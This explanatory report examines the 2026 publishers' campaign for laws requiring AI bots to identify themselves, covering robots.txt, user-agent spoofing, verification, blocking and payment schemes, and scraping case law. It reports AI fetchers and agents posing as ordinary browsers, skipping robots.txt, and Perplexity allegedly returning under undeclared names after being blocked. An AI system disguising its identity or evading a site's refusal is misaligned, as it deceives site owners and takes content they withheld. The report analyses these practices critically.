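# The publishers' campaign for US and European laws requiring AI bots to identify themselves

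## How web bots identify themselves

In the autumn of 2026 news publishers in the United States and Britain asked lawmakers to make AI bots identify themselves to the websites they visit. A bot is software that requests web pages automatically. AI companies run bots, or buy from firms that run them, to gather text for training models and answering users' questions. On 29 September more than 300 news publishers went to Washington to press Congress to pass the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would require such bots to give their identity and purpose (Guaglione, *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’*, 2026). In mid-October Tobitt reported that the bosses of eight UK national newspapers had written to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of a British bill with much the same aim (*Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*, 2026). The publishers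 complain that a bot can visit a site without revealing who runs it, which is possible because of the way the web handles requests.

### One request under two names

To get a page, a browser or a bot sends the website's server a few lines of text, the request. The server learns three things that matter here: the IP address the request came from, the page the visitor wants, and the user-agent string, a line in which the requesting software names itself. Simplified, an invented request from a bot that declares itself might look like this:

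```
IP address:  192.0.2.44
Page:        /politics/budget-vote
User-Agent:  Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; ExampleBot/1.0; operated by Example AI)
```

The operator, meaning the company that runs the bot, can change one line and send the request again, this time with a browser's string (shortened here):

```
IP address:  192.0.2.44
Page:        /politics/budget-vote
User-Agent:  Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) ... Chrome/131.0.0.0
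```

The first request gives the newspaper a bot's name and a company. The newspaper can look the bot up, count its visits, block it, or write to Example AI and ask for payment. It can't tell from the request whether the name is real, since anyone could have typed that line, or what Example AI will do with the article. The second request shows only that the visitor's software claims to be Chrome on a Windows computer. A subscriber using Chrome on Windows would send the same information.

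The IP address is harder to falsify. The server replies to that address, so a sender who made one up would never receive the page. But an address identifies a connection and the network company that holds the address, and an operator who wants to avoid recognition can rent many connections.

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and filters traffic for many websites, warns in its documentation that any client can send any user-agent string. Bots' strings also often look like browsers' strings. Almost every browser's string opens with "Mozilla/5.0" for historical reasons, according to MDN's *User-Agent*, a reference page for web developers, and many bots' strings do too. One of the bots run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sends a string that differs from that of Chrome on a Mac essentially only in its ending, which gives the bot's name and a link to an explanatory page.

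Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, ran much the same comparison on 10,000 of the most popular websites. They fetched pages with Chrome's string and again, within a minute or two, with strings that named other software, including ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software gives when it opens a page for someone using ChatGPT. They kept the address and the software's technical traits the same. Under the ChatGPT-User name, 74% of sites returned the same page, 5% returned an altered one and 21% refused. Across the AI names they tried, between 18% and 28% of sites refused, compared with 5.7% for an unknown bot's name and 0.5% for Firefox's. Many sites evidently act on the string even though they have no reason to trust it, so an AI bot that gives its real name gets fewer pages than one that gives a browser's name.

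Sites and the security firms they hire also check signals other than the user-agent string. Chen and colleagues list the visitor's IP address and its reputation, how the visitor's software sets up an encrypted connection, whether it runs the scripts on a page, and how the visitor behaves over time. These signals can suggest that a visitor identifying itself as Chrome is a bot, but they seldom reveal the name of the company behind it, which a publisher needs to complain, sue or send an invoice.

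### What robots.txt can do

The oldest method of controlling bots leaves the decision to the bot. A website can place a text file called robots.txt at its top level and list there, by name, which bots may fetch which parts of the site. Four lines are enough to shut out ExampleBot and admit everyone else:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site, and the asterisk for any bot that the file does not name.

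According to Illyes in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, Martijn Koster came up with the protocol in 1994 after his website was overwhelmed by crawlers, which are bots that go from page to page collecting them. Search engines adopted the convention, which stayed informal for more than 20 years. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues.

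Under RFC 9309, a crawler downloads a site's robots.txt file and obeys the group of rules headed by its own name. If there is no such group, it obeys the group headed by an asterisk, and if that is missing too, no rules apply. The weak point is that operators choose their crawlers' names. Suppose a site blocks Example AI's bot by name but allows all others. If Example AI renames the bot OtherBot, it may fetch everything and still comply with the standard. A bot that poses as Chrome can skip the file, as browsers do.

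The newspaper could write "Disallow" under the asterisk instead. That would turn away every bot that obeys the file and is not named in it, including search engines and archives the newspaper might welcome. It would still not stop a bot that ignores the file, because the server does not enforce it. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and that a site that needs real control should use a security measure such as a login.

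"Robots Exclusion Protocol" (RFC 9309), an IETF standard, recommends much of what publishers now want the law to require. It says a crawler's user-agent string should include the crawler's name and describe its purpose. In IETF documents, "should" marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason, and the standard sets no penalty for doing so.

### Checking a claimed name

A site that receives a request under the name "Googlebot", Google's search crawler, can check the name, for example by looking for the request's IP address in a list that Google publishes. OpenAI publishes the addresses of each of its bots, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also publishes a list. If the address is not on the operator's list, the name is probably false.

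The other check uses the domain name system (DNS), the directory that links names such as googlebot.com to IP addresses. In Google's example, a site receives a request from 66.249.66.1 and does a reverse lookup to find the name listed for that address, which is `crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com`. The site then looks up the address for that name and gets 66.249.66.1 back. The second lookup is necessary because whoever controls an IP address can enter any name against it, so an impostor could make the first lookup return a Google name. But only Google can decide which addresses the googlebot.com names point to.

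Google now offers both the lookup and a public list, but in 2006 it preferred the lookup because lists go out of date. It had moved its crawler to new addresses a couple of years earlier and had trouble alerting site owners who had written the old ones into their settings.

Some bots use another bot's name, though perhaps not many. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) examined web traffic at one institution and found that 99.62% of visits under the name Googlebot came from a single Google network, and 99.76% of visits under the name GPTBot, an OpenAI bot, came from a single Microsoft network. The researchers counted 33 possibly false visits out of 9,103 for Googlebot, and 381 out of 15,132 for Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu. They suspected that their institution's filters had already removed some impostors, so the true rates may be higher.

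Bots that pass the check can retrieve many more pages. Chen and colleagues could imitate the name Claude-User but could not send requests from Anthropic's addresses, so they also asked Anthropic's real fetcher to retrieve a sample of 326 pages. It received 77% of the pages that their imitation had been denied. So at least some sites refuse bots with AI names because they cannot verify the name.

Both checks test the identity a visitor claims, so they can show whether a visitor calling itself Googlebot is Googlebot. They do not help publishers detect a bot that calls itself Chrome, because Chrome's users connect from everywhere and no list of their addresses exists.

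Even a confirmed address does not always show who wanted the page. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* cautions that its lists identify traffic from a network OpenAI operates, not any particular user. Google has one list of addresses for fetches triggered by its cloud customers' own websites, so a request can come from a Google machine on another company's behalf. Some operators have begun to attach a cryptographic signature to each request, which ties it to the operator more firmly than an address does.

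### Training, search indexing and retrieval

A verified name still leaves open what the operator will do with the page. AI companies put fetched pages to three main uses. In training, a developer feeds the text to a model, which learns from it. In search indexing, a search engine records what the page contains so that it can list the page in its results. In retrieval, an AI system fetches the page at the moment a user asks a question and draws on it for the answer. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* sorts the main AI bots in roughly this way:

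| Operator | Training | Search indexing | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | none listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

Publishers depend on readers visiting their sites, where they see advertising or subscribe. Search listings can bring in readers, but training a model on articles does not, because the finished model retains information from them and need not link to the source. The effect of retrieval is harder to judge because the answer may cite the article, but a user who has the answer may see no reason to open it.

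A site that refuses every AI bot may therefore become harder to find through AI services. OpenAI says that a site that refuses OAI-SearchBot will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, although it may still appear as a plain link. Anthropic warns that refusing its search or retrieval bot may make a site less visible to Claude's users, while refusing ClaudeBot only signals that the site's future material should stay out of training data.

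Candr Media, which owns the product-testing site Trusted Reviews, was among the first publishers to write "search-only" conditions into its website terms, as Ponsford reported in *Publishers versus bots* (2026). Site owners in general also treat bots differently depending on their use, though less sharply than the publishers' campaign might suggest. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 4.0% of the sites it examined barred Googlebot in robots.txt, 6.5% barred ChatGPT-User, and 9.5% barred CCBot, whose collections AI developers use heavily for training. More than 14% of news and politics sites barred GPTBot. Some news outlets barred every well-known AI crawler except one, because they had a licensing agreement with that crawler's operator.

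This works only as far as operators keep the uses separate and follow their own descriptions. As *terms.txt* (2026) points out, a site can use robots.txt only to allow or disallow a named bot on a given path, not to specify a use such as training. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may fetch a page once and use it for both purposes. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) describes Google-Extended, a name that a site can put in robots.txt to control whether Google uses its content to train and ground its Gemini models. Google's ordinary crawlers, rather than a bot of that name, collect the page, and Google applies the preference afterwards, so a publisher cannot tell from its server logs whether Google has respected it.

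Operators also disagree about whether a bot acting on a user's request must obey robots.txt. Anthropic lets sites exclude Claude-User through robots.txt. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person started the visit. Google's user-triggered fetchers ignore the rules.

Newer signals let publishers specify how their content may be used without naming individual bots. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) notes that Cloudflare has introduced a line for robots.txt that gives separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic began to recognise a general "no AI training" signal based on an IETF draft, though a rule that names ClaudeBot overrides it. With these signals, publishers do not have to keep up with every new bot name. However, the signals are still only requests, and the traffic between a bot and a server would not reveal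 a breach.

### Who runs the bot

The bots in the table belong to the companies that use what they fetch. This is the simplest arrangement for a publisher, because a truthful name identifies the developer, and the developer has published a policy the publisher can hold it to.

Third-party scrapers collect web content and sell it to others, including AI developers. *A new bill targets bad bots that scrape websites without permission*, from AdExchanger, quotes Danielle Coffey as saying that such bots are "creating a reseller market". Coffey heads the News/Media Alliance, the American trade body that organised the Washington trip. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that deceptive bots feed a $1bn trade in content. Even if a publisher refuses GPTBot and ClaudeBot and both stay away, an AI company may still buy the publisher's articles from a scraper.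 If the scraper identified itself truthfully, the site could refuse it, but the name alone would not reveal the scraper's customers.

Like a third-party scraper, Common Crawl gathers web content that other organisations use, but it gives its collections away and its bot, CCBot, identifies itself. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) therefore included CCBot in a list of 63 AI-related bot names, although no AI company runs it.

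An AI agent carries out tasks for a user, such as comparing prices or filling in a form, and visits websites to do so. Some agents identify themselves. Google's agent uses the name Google-Agent and has its own list of IP addresses, and Google is testing signed requests for it, according to http.dev's *User agent*. Others give a browser's name. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded requests from six agents, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and classed all six user-agent strings as Chrome or Edge. Four of the agents, including those three, used a label for Chrome running without a visible window, which a site can treat as a sign of automation. The agent Skyvern sent an ordinary Chrome string, and its requests most resembled a human visitor's.

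People disagree about how an agent should identify itself. Its user could have opened the same page by hand, and might see the agent as a kind of browser. The publisher sees software reading an article in place of a person who would have seen the advertisements. Agents are hardest to detect when they control the browser on the user's own computer. Their requests then come from the user's home connection with the browser's usual user-agent string, and the user may already be logged in to a subscription, so a site that checks only user-agent strings and IP addresses can't distinguish the agent from the user.

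## Blocking AI bots and measuring the ones that hide, 2023 to 2026

News publishers began to name AI bots in their robots.txt files in mid-2023, according to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, which examined archived copies of the files. That August OpenAI published the name of its training bot, GPTBot, so sites could list it. Over the next three years publishers added blocking by network companies, paywalls for bots, and machine-readable licence terms. These defences depend on knowing which visitors are bots and who runs them. Undeclared bots get past most of them and tend to be missing from the statistics that publishers use to argue for a disclosure duty.

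### Rules in robots.txt

In April 2023, robots.txt rules against AI crawlers were almost nonexistent. A year later, by a count that *terms.txt* cites, they covered more than 5% of the text in the web collections studied, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* checked 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. By May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI bot, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. An AI company that obeys robots.txt may therefore lose much of the reliable news and keep nearly all of the misinformation.

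There is some evidence that the rules keep declared bots away. TollBit, a company that tracks bots for publishers and runs a paywall for them, found in *State of the Bots* (2025) that 52.5% of American sites disallowed GPTBot in the second quarter of 2025, but only 13.5% of Asia-Pacific sites did. The Asia-Pacific sites received over three times as many AI bot requests as American sites, and TollBit suspects a connection. However, European sites disallowed GPTBot slightly less often than American ones (45.8%) and received 27% fewer requests, so the rules can't be the whole explanation.

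The rules are less common outside the news business, but they are spreading. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's data, found that 21.5% of 4,468 robots.txt files disallowed GPTBot on 30 November 2026, up from 12.8% of a slightly smaller set eight weeks earlier.

Publishers that block AI crawlers seem to lose some readers. PPC Land reports that researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that weekly traffic fell roughly 7% within six weeks at news publishers that blocked them. The fall appeared in browsing data from a panel of people, so it was not just a drop in bot visits. A publisher can lose these readers and still have its articles copied, because an undeclared bot can ignore robots.txt.

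### Blocking by network providers

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, but a network provider such as Cloudflare can block bots. Requests to a website that uses Cloudflare reach Cloudflare's machines first, and these can return an error code instead of the page. In July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would block AI scrapers by default (Waugh, 2025, *Third-party scrapers are stealing publisher content to order for AI companies*). Owners of newly added sites now had to choose to allow AI crawlers, instead of having to block them.

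A year later Cloudflare divided the block into separate settings for search, training and agents. The "agent" category includes retrieval bots such as ChatGPT-User. According to PPC Land, since 15 September 2026 Cloudflare has by default blocked training and agent bots, but not search bots, from pages with advertisements on newly added sites. Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. It applies the stricter setting to crawlers that collect pages for both search and training. Cloudflare gives Googlebot as an example, so a publisher that blocks training can end up blocking Google's search crawler too.

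In November 2026, sites on Cloudflare's network refused 13.0% of requests from the AI bots that Cloudflare recognises, up from 5.9% in January, according to SEOmator.

When a bot doesn't declare itself, Cloudflare first has to work out that it is a bot. DataDome, which sells bot protection, tried ten automated visitors on 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten in, according to Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*. DataDome has a commercial interest in this result, and some sites may have let the bots in because they don't object to them, rather than because they failed to detect them.

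Detection can work well under laboratory conditions. *Whose Agent Are You?* combined several kinds of signal, from the timing of requests to the visitor's behaviour on the page, in a classifier that separated AI agents, crawlers and humans without error. But the study tested six agents on one website, and its human visitors all used the researchers' laptop. A newspaper has to tell bots from millions of readers on all sorts of devices, and each mistake may lock out a subscriber.

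### Payment and licence terms

Some publishers would rather charge bots than block them. According to Digiday, TollBit's service redirects bots that request an article to its own platform, which offers access for a fee. By TollBit's count, arrivals at this paywall rose by about 360% between the first and second quarters of 2025, but that figure does not show how many bots paid. One publishing executive told Digiday that "the revenue is not there yet".

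Cloudflare announced a similar scheme, pay per crawl, together with its default block in July 2025. The publisher sets a price. When a bot requests a page, Cloudflare replies with the price and the web's "payment required" code. If the bot's operator has agreed to pay, the bot can repeat the request and get the page. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the publisher.

Charging for each visit can miss later uses of a page, even when the bot identifies itself. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, all keep a copy of a page fetched for one user and use it to answer other users' questions. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to more than a day. A publisher who charges per fetch would be paid once and could not tell how many answers had used the copy. In July 2026 Cloudflare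 moved away from charging per crawl and towards paying publishers when an AI system uses their content in an answer. Counting answers is a better target than counting fetches, but only the AI company can see all the answers.

Really Simple Licensing, which a group of web companies and publishers including Reddit and Yahoo launched in September 2025, sets out licensing terms but does not collect payments. A site adds a line to robots.txt that points to a machine-readable licence file. The file can state that AI companies may use the site's pages free, with attribution, for a fee per crawl or for a fee each time an answer draws on them. This saves honest operators from negotiating with thousands of sites, but the file does not itself stop anyone from fetching a page. *terms.txt*, which proposes a rival protocol, makes the same complaint about robots.txt, calling it "a preference signal being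 asked to do the work of a licensing system".

An undeclared bot pays nothing under any of these arrangements, because the site mistakes it for a human reader and serves it the article. TollBit, which supports disclosure laws, writes in *Two governments, one message* (2026), "You cannot track, allow, block, or charge a visitor you cannot identify." The company would gain from such laws, since every bot that begins to identify itself is a potential customer for its paywall.

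### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare made the best-known accusation of hidden scraping against a particular AI company, Perplexity. TollBit had already noticed in late 2024 that sites which blocked Perplexity still received visitors through Perplexity's links, and inferred that it was still scraping them "under the radar", according to MediaPost's *AI Scavengers*. That was weak evidence, since Perplexity could have linked to an article it had found only in someone else's index.

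Cloudflare designed its test to rule out that possibility. It registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and gave each a robots.txt file that disallowed every bot. When it asked Perplexity about the domains, it got detailed answers about their contents. Cloudflare also examined traffic to its customers' sites and concluded that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, Perplexity returned without identifying itself. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare found that Perplexity used undeclared user-agent strings and changed source networks on sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. Cloudflare put this hidden traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared fetcher. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

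Perplexity denied Cloudflare's accusation. A spokesperson called the post a sales pitch and said its screenshots showed that no content had been accessed. Perplexity then argued that Cloudflare had mistaken the traffic of BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers, for Perplexity's own. It said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that software that fetches a page because a user just asked about it acts as the user's agent and is not a crawler.

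If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare's daily total is far too high. That would not explain the answers about the new domains. The two companies contradict each other on those facts, and an outsider would need the server logs to decide between them. The argument about agents bears on whether robots.txt should apply to an agent's visit, but it does not justify identifying that visit as Chrome instead of Perplexity. Cloudflare had launched its default block and payment scheme a month earlier, and a well-known offender made both look more necessary.

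For comparison, Cloudflare asked ChatGPT the same questions, and its fetcher read the robots.txt file and stopped. That result may no longer hold, because PPC Land reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed the language about robots.txt compliance for ChatGPT-User from its documentation.

### Which bots ignore robots.txt

TollBit publishes the figures the press cites most often. It counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, regardless of the operator's stated policy. By that definition, 3.3% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025.

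The latest edition covers the first half of 2026 and 3,906 publishers. About 15% of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached disallowed pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. This figure is not comparable with the earlier series, which gave a share of all AI bots' requests. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt.

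TollBit could list these three bots only because they gave their names. The bypass figures therefore mostly measure declared bots ignoring robots.txt, which a disclosure law would not prevent. OpenAI says that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, and a publisher who objects can have Cloudflare block it by name. Some of the bypasses may also come from impostors using a well-known bot's name. PPC Land points out that a bot cannot break a rule if nobody has named it, so a bot can look obedient merely because few sites have written a rule for it. Only 9% of the European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User.

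TollBit's sample also shifts from one edition to the next. In 2025 TollBit found that European sites got fewer AI requests than American ones. In 2026 the median European site got four times as many requests as the median North American site, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. Cloudflare told Digiday that its own data showed more bot requests in North America, and DataDome saw no consistent gap. Grzegorz Piechota, a researcher at the news-media association INMA, suggested that the mix of publishers among TollBit's customers (only 456 of the 3,906 are European) might explain part of the result.

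Academic studies are smaller, but the researchers control the websites, so they know what each bot was shown. Chen, Canini and colleagues put test pages on two of their own servers and asked AI services questions about them between September and November 2026. Each address contained a tag for the service they were asking, so they knew which service had sent a request, whatever name the bot gave.

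OpenAI's fetcher identified itself as ChatGPT-User and Anthropic's as Claude-User, while xAI's identified itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac. The xAI fetcher's requests came from more than a thousand networks, and in a check of 100 of them only 38 came from hosting companies, so a site looking for data-centre traffic would have missed most of them. Only Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt, and it did so within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The test files allowed every bot to access every page, so the researchers did not observe any violations. Their conclusion that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt rests on the fact that the two companies' fetchers never requested it.

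In this test, OpenAI and xAI both skipped the file, but only OpenAI disclosed its identity. A law requiring disclosure would change xAI's behaviour but not OpenAI's.

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace undeclared bots through chatbots' answers. The researchers built 20 websites, each with ten blanks in its text that were filled differently for every visiting bot. One bot might read that Alice comes from New York and another that she comes from Los Angeles. The researchers then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot kept repeating details that only one bot had seen, that bot had probably supplied the chatbot with the text.

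Many of the chatbots relied on visitors that looked like ordinary browsers, and some of these switched between several browser names. Chatbots also repeated details that the researchers had given only to search engines' crawlers, in some cases contradicting what the company had said about its sources. Once a search engine had indexed a page, neither a robots.txt rule nor taking the site offline did much to keep the content out of answers. A newspaper that wants to stay in search results can't easily prevent chatbots from getting its content this way. Requiring bots to identify themselves to the newspaper's site would not reveal the practice, because the search crawler already identifies itself truthfully and the chatbot never visits.

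The method shows who feeds whom, though it can't tell a publisher what share of its traffic is undeclared.

Evidence on third-party scrapers comes mainly from TollBit, which bought top-tier subscriptions to commercial scraping services and ran them against 30 prominent publishers' sites, some of them paywalled. TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) reports that some of the services returned the full text of paywalled articles. TollBit also ran the services against its own server and read the logs. None of them requested robots.txt before taking the page, and all of them identified themselves as browsers. The test shows that undeclared scraping is for sale, but TollBit chose the services, and the results don't show who buys from them or how often.

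### Why undeclared bots are hard to count

When a bot passes for a person, the site's log counts it as one, which both lowers the number of bots and raises the number of people in the ratio between them. If a newspaper gets 1,000 visits, with 870 from people, 30 from declared AI bots and 100 from undeclared ones, the log will show 30 bots and 970 people, or one bot for every 32 people. The true figure is 130 bots to 870 people, or about one to seven.

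TollBit's ratios of bots to people can count disguised bots as human. TollBit recorded one AI visitor in 200 at the start of 2025 and one AI visit for every 31 human visits at the end of the year. In the first half of 2026, European sites saw about one for every 33. TollBit warned in 2025 that human traffic would seem to recover as more bots used ordinary browsers. So if the ratio levels off, scraping may have slowed, or more bots may have stopped identifying themselves.

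Companies such as DataDome try to identify undeclared bots by their behaviour. This can catch some of them, but it will also class some people as bots, and outsiders have no independent list of the true bots to check the results against. These companies also sell protection against bots, so they benefit from high counts. At some publishers DataDome found about one AI visit for every ten human visits, roughly three times TollBit's average, and DataDome's head of threat research told Digiday that the variation between publishers was "massive".

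Bot visits are an imperfect measure of how much AI companies use a publisher's content. If a company answers a hundred questions from one stored copy, the publisher sees a single request.

### The claim that bots outnumber people

The campaign's fact sheet on News/Media Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* states that "Researchers now say there are more bots than humans on the internet," but does not name the researchers. The claim probably comes from Cloudflare, whose chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced on 3 June 2026 that bots had overtaken people on its network. IBM gives the bots' share as 57.6% of requests.

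Bots' share of web traffic depends on which requests are counted. Digital Applied's *AI Crawler & Bot Traffic 2026* (2026) gives it as 57.5% of requests for HTML, the files that contain the text of web pages. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare's data, gives it as 35.2% of all web traffic in June 2026. When a person opens an article, the browser requests the HTML file and then perhaps dozens more for the pictures, fonts, scripts and advertisements, while a bot that wants only the text can stop after the first. Counting every request therefore makes people look far busier, and counting only HTML requests allows a more even comparison.

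Other companies, measuring their own customers' traffic, find that about half of it comes from bots. The security firm Thales puts the share at 53% of internet traffic, Chang (2026) writes on its blog. The network company Fastly puts it at 49% of website traffic, and Tobitt adds that Fastly called 99% of this bot traffic unwanted or unverifiable. The 99% figure combines bots that a site doesn't want with bots whose identity nobody can confirm, so it can't be used to estimate how many are hiding.

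The claim is therefore fair for page requests on Cloudflare's network but wrong for all of its traffic. It is also about requests rather than bots, and a single bot can send millions of requests. More important for the campaign, these totals cover all bots, including search crawlers, tools that check whether a site is working, and programs that try stolen passwords, and AI bots are a minority. The data company 51Degrees estimated that AI bots made up 13% of web traffic in September 2026, according to *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, AI bots sent 32.49% of requests from bots whose identity Cloudflare has verified, according to *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026), but a list of verified bots leaves out the ones the publishers are complaining about.

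New York news organisations that backed the state's bill made a narrower claim, that more than half of the traffic at some news sites is non-human, according to GovTech's *New York May Ban Identity-Concealing Bots From News Sites*. The article does not name the sites or give a method. The claim is quite possibly true, given the network-wide figures, but "non-human" again includes every bot. TollBit's ratio of one AI visit to 31 human ones would make declared AI bots about 3% of visits by AI bots and people together, and DataDome's highest figures would make them about 9%. For the non-human share to exceed half, a site would need a great many other bots or undeclared AI bots, and the publishers have not shown which.

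### The $1bn scraping trade

Digiday's *From ad tech tax to AI data brokers* and Tobitt both attribute the estimate that scraping is a $1bn industry to Matthew Scott Goldstein, a media consultant, who took it from the market-research firm Mordor Intelligence. Goldstein's report on what he calls the scraper economy names 21 companies, including Firecrawl, Exa and Bright Data, and TollBit's index lists nearly 40.

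Neither Tobitt nor Digiday explains what Mordor counted to reach $1bn. Scraping companies sell much more than news. Zyte, one of the larger ones, advertises product listings, job adverts, property data and social media posts alongside articles on the site where it published *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*. If the figure covers the whole industry, it includes what retailers pay to track competitors' prices, and the part that comes from news articles, or from AI companies buying them, could be much smaller. The figure also doesn't measure how much scraping is undeclared or how much money publishers have lost.

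### Server costs, lost readers and lost fees

Publishers describe three kinds of harm with different causes. The most tangible is the cost of serving and filtering bot requests. Amelia Binder of Axel Springer, which owns Politico, told AdExchanger that 25% of Politico's hosting costs go to bot management. The head of the Tampa Bay Times said in the same article that bot traffic affects the paper's ability to serve customers. The 25% figure is one company's account, given without a dollar amount, and presumably covers defence against all bots, not just AI bots.

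AI bots can put more load on a site than their number of visits suggests. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, has reported that AI crawlers favour rarely read pages. Chen, Canini and colleagues explain that this is expensive because Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages on servers near its readers, while requests for other pages go to its main data centres. In the researchers' tests, xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests for each question, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's sent one. When the server refused access to a page or returned a "not found" error, xAI's fetcher sent between 4 and 14 requests. None of the services waited when the server returned a response telling them to slow down.

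A declared bot costs as much to serve as an undeclared one, but disclosure could save publishers the cost of working out which visitors are bots and of serving the ones they would then refuse. Refusing a bot still takes some processing, as the New York bill's sponsors acknowledge in the justification that Tobitt quotes.

Much of publishers' loss of readers involves no hidden bot. A Pew Research Center study, reported in *terms.txt*, found that people who searched Google clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. Pew worked out who had seen a summary by running the searches again later, so some visits may be in the wrong group. Google's crawlers identify themselves, and publishers let them in because they need the search traffic, so a disclosure duty would not bring these readers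 back.

AI companies' services send publishers few visitors. TollBit reported that AI applications provided 0.12% of referrals to publishers' sites in late 2025, while Google provided 80.5%. At publishers without licensing deals, the click-through rate from AI platforms had fallen from 0.8% to 0.27%.

Cloudflare publishes a harsher-looking comparison, the number of pages a company's bots crawl for each visitor it sends back. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* put Anthropic's ratio at 286,000 to one in January 2025 and 38,000 to one that July. By SEOmator's latest figures, it has dropped to 486 to one, while Perplexity's has risen from 111 to one to 4,512 to one. Ratios that change this much so quickly are a poor basis for a law. They are also calculated only from declared bots, so they don't measure what undeclared bots take.

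Lost licence fees are the harm most closely tied to undeclared bots, but nobody has measured them. A publisher loses a fee only if the AI company would have paid for the article once it could no longer get it free, and an unknown number of companies would have done without. TollBit found that the most advanced scraping services, the illicit alternative to a licence, charge up to $22.50 for 1,000 pages, or a little over two cents a page. That money goes to the scraper, and nobody knows whether the same customers would pay it to the publisher instead. The publishers' case for disclosure depends a good deal on the assumption that they would.

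## From lawsuits to a disclosure law, 2024 to early 2026

Companies had already tried to stop scraping under American law by invoking the anti-hacking statute, their terms of use, the ban on bypassing copyright protection, and copyright itself. Technology platforms fought most of the leading cases, but the rulings also limit what a newspaper can do. By early 2026 none of these approaches gave a publisher a dependable way to keep a bot off a page that anyone can read, and publishers' trade bodies were drafting new laws.

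### Computer-access law and public pages

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, forbids people to access a computer "without authorization". The leading case on whether this covers scraping began in 2017, when LinkedIn told a small company, hiQ Labs, to stop collecting its members' public profiles. hiQ, which used the profiles to predict for employers which of their staff might leave, sued to keep its access. In April 2022, in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the federal appeals court for the western states upheld an order that made LinkedIn let hiQ in while the case continued. The judges thought the law probably did not apply to pages open to everyone, even if the owner had written to a visitor telling it to stay away, because they saw it as a law against breaking in and these pages need no password.

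A newspaper's free articles are in much the same position as those profiles. A login or paywall restricts access, but a publisher that depends on advertising and search traffic can't put everything behind one. Amazon's suit against Perplexity, which has since reached the same appeals court, raises the question again for AI agents.

The 2022 ruling was preliminary. That November the trial judge found, on separate grounds, that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, which forbade scraping. A month later hiQ ended the case by accepting a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. Suing for breach of contract therefore looked like the better route.

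### Contract terms

Bright Data, one of the larger scraping companies, collected public data from Facebook and Instagram. It had accounts on both services, so it had agreed to Meta's terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (January 2024), Judge Edward Chen ruled that those terms did not cover what a visitor did while logged out, and that Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Meta dropped the suit the next month.

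In May 2024, Judge William Alsup dismissed X's complaint in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, even though X's terms expressly banned scraping. X objected that Bright Data copied and sold posts, which belong to the users who wrote them. Alsup held that X could not use its terms to claim a power over copying that the Copyright Act had not given it. He relied on preemption, the doctrine that federal law displaces conflicting state law, including contract law. X also claimed that Bright Data had trespassed on its servers, but it had not alleged that the scraping impaired them. Alsup later let X try again with claims about strain on the servers.

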